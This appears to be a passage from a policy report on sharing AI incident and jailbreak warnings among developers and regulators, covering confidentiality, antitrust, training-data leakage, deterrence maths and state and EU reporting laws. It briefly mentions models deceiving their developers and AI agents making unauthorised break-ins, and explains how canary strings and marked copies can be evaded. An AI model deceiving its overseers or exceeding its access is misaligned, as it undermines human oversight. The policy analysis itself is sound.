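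The usual way to enforce use restrictions is to separate the staff. The people who receive warnings do not work on investigations or foreign operations, use their own computer system, and need written approval to pass anything to colleagues. This prevents casual misuse, since investigators cannot open the reports. It protects less against a deliberate decision by leadership to misuse them, because both groups answer to the same director. People also change jobs, and someone who has spent two years reading jailbreaks will remember them after joining a hacking unit.

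Having a separate organisation collect the reports is a stronger barrier. The best-known example in Wei and Heim's study is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. NASA does not regulate airlines, and it removes identifying details from the reports, so the FAA can learn about a hazard without learning which pilot reported it.

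That arrangement would protect a developer much better from a regulator than from an intelligence service. A regulator needs to know whose model failed before it can bring a case, while an intelligence service can use a jailbreak without knowing who reported it.

Independent auditors could inspect the log of transfers between an agency's defenders and its other staff. At American agencies, inspectors general can obtain the necessary access. But foreign members would have to trust these officials, because an intelligence service is unlikely to let a foreign auditor trace how it learned of a flaw. Even an honest auditor may reach no conclusion, since several people can discover the same flaw independently.

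The body would do better to admit particular agencies than whole governments. A country could join through its civilian cyber-defence office and agree that its intelligence service gets no account. The office might still pass a warning to that service, but it would have to break a specific promise to do so, and fewer people would have the warning to pass on.

### Commercial value and talks about slowing down

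The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers information about vulnerabilities, threats involving unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Information about capabilities is probably the most useful to a competitor, because it shows roughly how advanced the sender's models are. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, found the practical details of the agreement unclear.

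Courts deal with a similar problem when companies sue each other and the evidence contains trade secrets. One solution is a confidentiality ring, a short list of people, often outside lawyers and experts, who may see the documents. In a case involving the train company RegioJet, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that national courts may use such rings even where EU directives do not explicitly provide for them (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). In a 2024 case on trade secrets, Germany's Federal Supreme Court asked whether disclosure was "suitable, necessary, and appropriate".

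In an AI body, each developer could name a few security engineers who are allowed to open sensitive reports and who agree not to work on new models for a set period. This confidentiality ring would be weaker than a court's. A judge can punish a lawyer who leaks, but an engineer who passes on a rival's method may be helping her employer, the only organisation that could discipline her. She also has to tell colleagues what to fix, and a precise instruction can reveal most of the secret. Outside experts could compare reports from several developers, so that each company's engineers see only the findings about their own models.

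A different legal problem arises if members discuss slowing down. Suppose three developers learn through the body that their next models share a dangerous ability, and agree to postpone release until they have better safeguards. The delay may protect the public, but it spares each company from the others' competition. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's main ban on anti-competitive agreements, expressly mentions agreements that limit or control "technical development". The article allows exceptions for some beneficial agreements, under strict conditions.

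An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that the ban protected the public from unsafe work. The US Supreme Court rejected that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The case was about prices, so it does not settle how a court would treat a joint pause, but it suggests that good safety motives would not be enough. Wei and Heim say policymakers should clarify, among other questions, how antitrust law treats safety information.

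The body can avoid most of this risk by confining itself to facts. Staff would send the same finding to each developer, and each would decide alone whether to delay. Members would not be allowed to discuss release dates, prices or computing budgets at meetings, and a competition lawyer would attend to enforce this. The rule is easier to enforce than most because the body controls the agenda and keeps the minutes, though it cannot stop executives from calling each other. If governments want a coordinated pause, they should order it or create a legal exemption for it, rather than leave companies to arrange one through a body that exists to share warnings.

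### Reuse by machines

A developer can also break a use restriction by accident. An employee might save a warning about a jailbreak in the company's document store, where an automated process collects it to train an internal model. The model could later output the jailbreak to someone who should not see it. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, and engineers cannot easily remove the influence of one document after training. An analyst's AI assistant can cause a similar problem by summarising a warning and leaving out the label that restricts its use.

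A ban on all training on shared information would defeat much of the purpose of sharing it, because developers use examples of jailbreaks to build safeguards. The rule should instead depend on what the trained system can produce. A filter that outputs only "allow" or "block" can be trained on a jailbreak with little risk of repeating it. A developer that trains a general model to refuse the jailbreak should have to test the model for leaks afterwards, because it can repeat what it was trained on.

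Senders can help keep their records out of training data by putting a unique string of random characters in each one. A developer's software can then discard any document that contains the string. An auditor can also give the trained model the first half of the string and see whether it supplies the rest. Researchers who publish tests for AI models already use such strings for the same purpose.

A model that completes the string was almost certainly trained on the record. Failure to complete it is much weaker evidence that the model wasn't, because the model may have learned the contents without memorising the string, and a paraphrase or translation of the record will usually omit it.

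Automated analysis can reveal information that no single record contains. Suppose the body publicly reports that an unnamed developer had four incidents in August. A program could identify the developer by comparing the dates with public notices of service failures. The body could instead publish only totals that combine several companies, but outsiders would then learn less.

### When a member has reason to comply

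None of these remedies makes misuse impossible, so a member's behaviour also depends on what it expects to happen if it cheats. A simple condition, which is only an illustration, is that a member complies when

p × L > G

where p is the chance that someone detects the misuse and traces it to that member, L is what the member would lose through sanctions, and G is what it would gain from the misuse. If G is 10 and L is 40, p must exceed 10/40, or 25 per cent.

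Access logs and marked copies both raise the chance of detecting misuse, though a log is of little further use once a member has downloaded the file. To mark copies, staff choose places in the text where either of two wordings would do and give each recipient a different combination, so the wording of a leaked copy shows whose it was. Eight such choices make 256 different copies, enough for a body the size of the Egmont Group, which has 177 members.

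A member can remove the marks by having an AI model rewrite the text, or by comparing copies with another member and deleting the differences. Staff cannot mark text that must stay exact, such as a server address or a jailbreak that depends on its wording. If a hacker steals the file from an honest member, the marks point to that member.

The table uses invented figures, with G fixed at 10. The figures for cases without marks rest on the assumption that staff can only guess which recipient was responsible.

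| Misuse | Chance that someone notices | Chance of naming the right member | p | L must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak, one recipient | 80% | 100% | 80% | 12.5 |
| Leak, 20 recipients, no marks | 80% | 5% | 4% | 250 |
| Leak, 20 recipients, marks survive half the time | 80% | 52.5% | 42% | about 24 |
| Secret use inside a member, 20 recipients | 5% | 5% | 0.25% | 4,000 |

With L at 40, the threat deters leaks when there is only one recipient or the copies are marked. It does not deter a leak of unmarked copies sent to 20 recipients. The true p in that case is even lower than one in twenty, and close to zero, because a fair body would not punish anyone on a one-in-twenty guess. Secret use is even harder to deter, because it leaves staff no leaked copy to examine.

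An audit of the member's internal records would help most with secret use, since the auditor already knows whose records she is reading. If an audit had a 30 per cent chance of uncovering the misuse, p would pass the 25 per cent threshold. Companies will resist giving outsiders this access, and an audit is possible only if the records exist. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief, recommends that governments specify what data frontier developers must preserve. The recommendation is meant to support incident investigations, but the same records could help an auditor.

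The founders could also raise L. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that developers pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back gradually as long as they take part in good faith. The deposit is meant to encourage reporting, but it could also help enforce a use restriction. In the example, a deposit worth 60 would raise L to 100 and lower the required p to 10 per cent. L would fall again as the developer got its money back, so the body should keep some of the deposit for as long as the developer remains a member.

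Reducing G, the value of misuse, is more dependable because it doesn't require catching anyone. If minimisation and delay cut G from 10 to 4, the required p also falls to 10 per cent, without any deposit. This still may not deter an intelligence service that values one undisclosed flaw far more than its membership, or a member that has little to lose because it already plans to leave.

### What regulators may do with incident reports

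A regulator that uses a warning to fine its sender may be acting properly, since enforcing the law is its job. Whether this is misuse depends on the law under which the regulator received the information. Developers already have reporting duties in Europe and California, and New York's begin on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
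| Recipient | The European Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a finding or reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Who else may receive reports | Other authorities; foreign governments with confidentiality agreements | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other government bodies; the office must consider the attorney general |
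| Protection from disclosure | Confidentiality, with public-interest limits | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests |
| Bar on using a report against its sender | None stated | None stated | None stated in the reporting section |

#### Europe

The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets the European deadlines for reporting incidents. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice Key Takeaways* says a developer has two days to report that its model has caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* notes that the code leaves the criteria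 for reporting open, so developers have some freedom to decide what to report.

The EU relies more on confidentiality than on use restrictions. The European Commission's *Recital 167* says that everyone who applies the AI Act should protect trade secrets, but it also lists the Act's "effective implementation" and the integrity of criminal proceedings as interests to protect. An official can therefore keep a report secret from competitors and still use it in a case against the developer. Margoni and King (2026) add that the Act makes this confidentiality subject to EU rules on lawful disclosure and the public interest.

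The Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with the EU's data breach rules, under which reporting does not automatically lead to sanctions, but questions whether the principle will hold in practice. Even if it does, the assurance is modest, because a developer may still have to describe exactly what went wrong.

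#### California and New York

Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reports go to an emergency-management office rather than a dedicated AI regulator. The office or the attorney general can pass them on, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and cybersecurity. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the New York office "may" consider such risks. It must consider sending reports to the attorney general, who can sue developers under the RAISE Act. The office can also make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

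The records exemption stops a journalist from requesting a report, but it does not by itself stop a plaintiff from demanding the same documents in a lawsuit. It also does not stop the state from acting on what it reads. The federal Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 bars state regulators from acting on the threat indicators it covers. A developer that reports the same break-in through both channels could therefore have that protection in only one of them.

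California's attorney general can also seek up to $1 million from a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million that fails to report an incident. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face that penalty. In New York, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and victims cannot sue under the state's Act, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk.

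### The arguments for protection and for stronger duties

People often hide mistakes when they expect punishment. In one survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in court. Their study of nine safety-critical industries also cites research suggesting that companies fearing lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, which would leave a regulator with less evidence. The physicians were only predicting their own behaviour, and individuals may respond differently from companies with legal departments.

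NASA's aviation reporting system is better evidence because people have used it. It has received more than two million reports since 1975, and the FAA cannot use them for enforcement, with certain exceptions. NASA also ran a railway system modeled on it, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. So protection helps only if members also get something useful back. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where developers compete over technical details and employees have almost no unions to help run such a scheme.

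The same study also contains evidence for mandatory reporting. State laws that required companies to report data breaches to attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1 per cent on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some of those laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption to avoid reporting breaches in which the thief had also stolen the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this loophole. Cybersecurity is closer to AI threats than medicine is, but outsiders often discover a data breach through its victims, and a near miss inside a laboratory may have none.

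GovAI begins its case for stronger duties with the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI told the EU authorities about it, but California officials said it did not meet the state's reporting threshold. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, explain why it might not have. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same four ways. Three of these definitions require actual harm, at least bodily injury. The fourth requires that a model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer may have to investigate thoroughly before it knows whether that happened, even though the report is meant to give the government that information.

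Even when a duty applies, the required report can be very short. California and New York ask for the date, the reason the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to demand details such as how the developer detected the breach, how long detection took, and whether there were earlier warning signs. GovAI would go further by requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and making developers plan repairs, with someone checking that they carry them out.

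The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. GovAI also recommends trying out safe harbours to protect developers that report early and candidly. Arnold and Llerena want confidentiality, and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports. Their main disagreement with a strict no-enforcement rule is over what happens when a developer says too little. The public should not have to depend on a developer's willingness to talk about a serious incident. A voluntary body can ask again, but a regulator with the powers they propose could compel an answer.

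### Separate channels

One compromise, in line with Wei and Heim's suggestion of separate systems, is to give the regulator and the shared body different documents. The regulator gets a compulsory report of what happened and who was affected, and can investigate further. The body gets the technical warning and a candid account of near misses, and a rule bars anyone from using that account to punish the sender.

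The protection should cover the account a developer writes for the body, but not records that already existed. Otherwise a company could send its most damaging emails to the body and claim that no regulator may use them. A regulator that obtains the original emails or logs under its own powers should be free to rely on them.

Some events should also fall outside the protection. The American aviation rule excludes accidents and criminal offences. Copying those exclusions would be awkward, because an AI agent's unauthorised break-in may look like a crime even when nobody intended it, and engineers would hesitate to report the cases the body most needs. It would suit AI better to exclude deliberate wrongdoing by people and to require an alert to the authorities when lives are in immediate danger. California and New York already require that alert within 24 hours.

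Two channels mean more paperwork, which is already a serious problem in American cybersecurity. Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal incident-reporting requirements across 22 agencies. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a better model because it takes a single report and sends it to the agencies concerned. An AI version could use one form with a factual part for the regulator and a protected part for the body, each going directly to its recipient.

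The split leaves one gap, because the body's staff may learn of an incident that a developer has illegally kept from the regulator. Members will stop confiding in staff who pass on the details, but if staff do nothing, developers can use the body to hide incidents. Staff could instead ask the sender to confirm in writing that it has filed every report the law requires, and let the regulator check that the confirmation exists without seeing the warning. A developer could still lie, but the regulator could later use the false confirmation against it.
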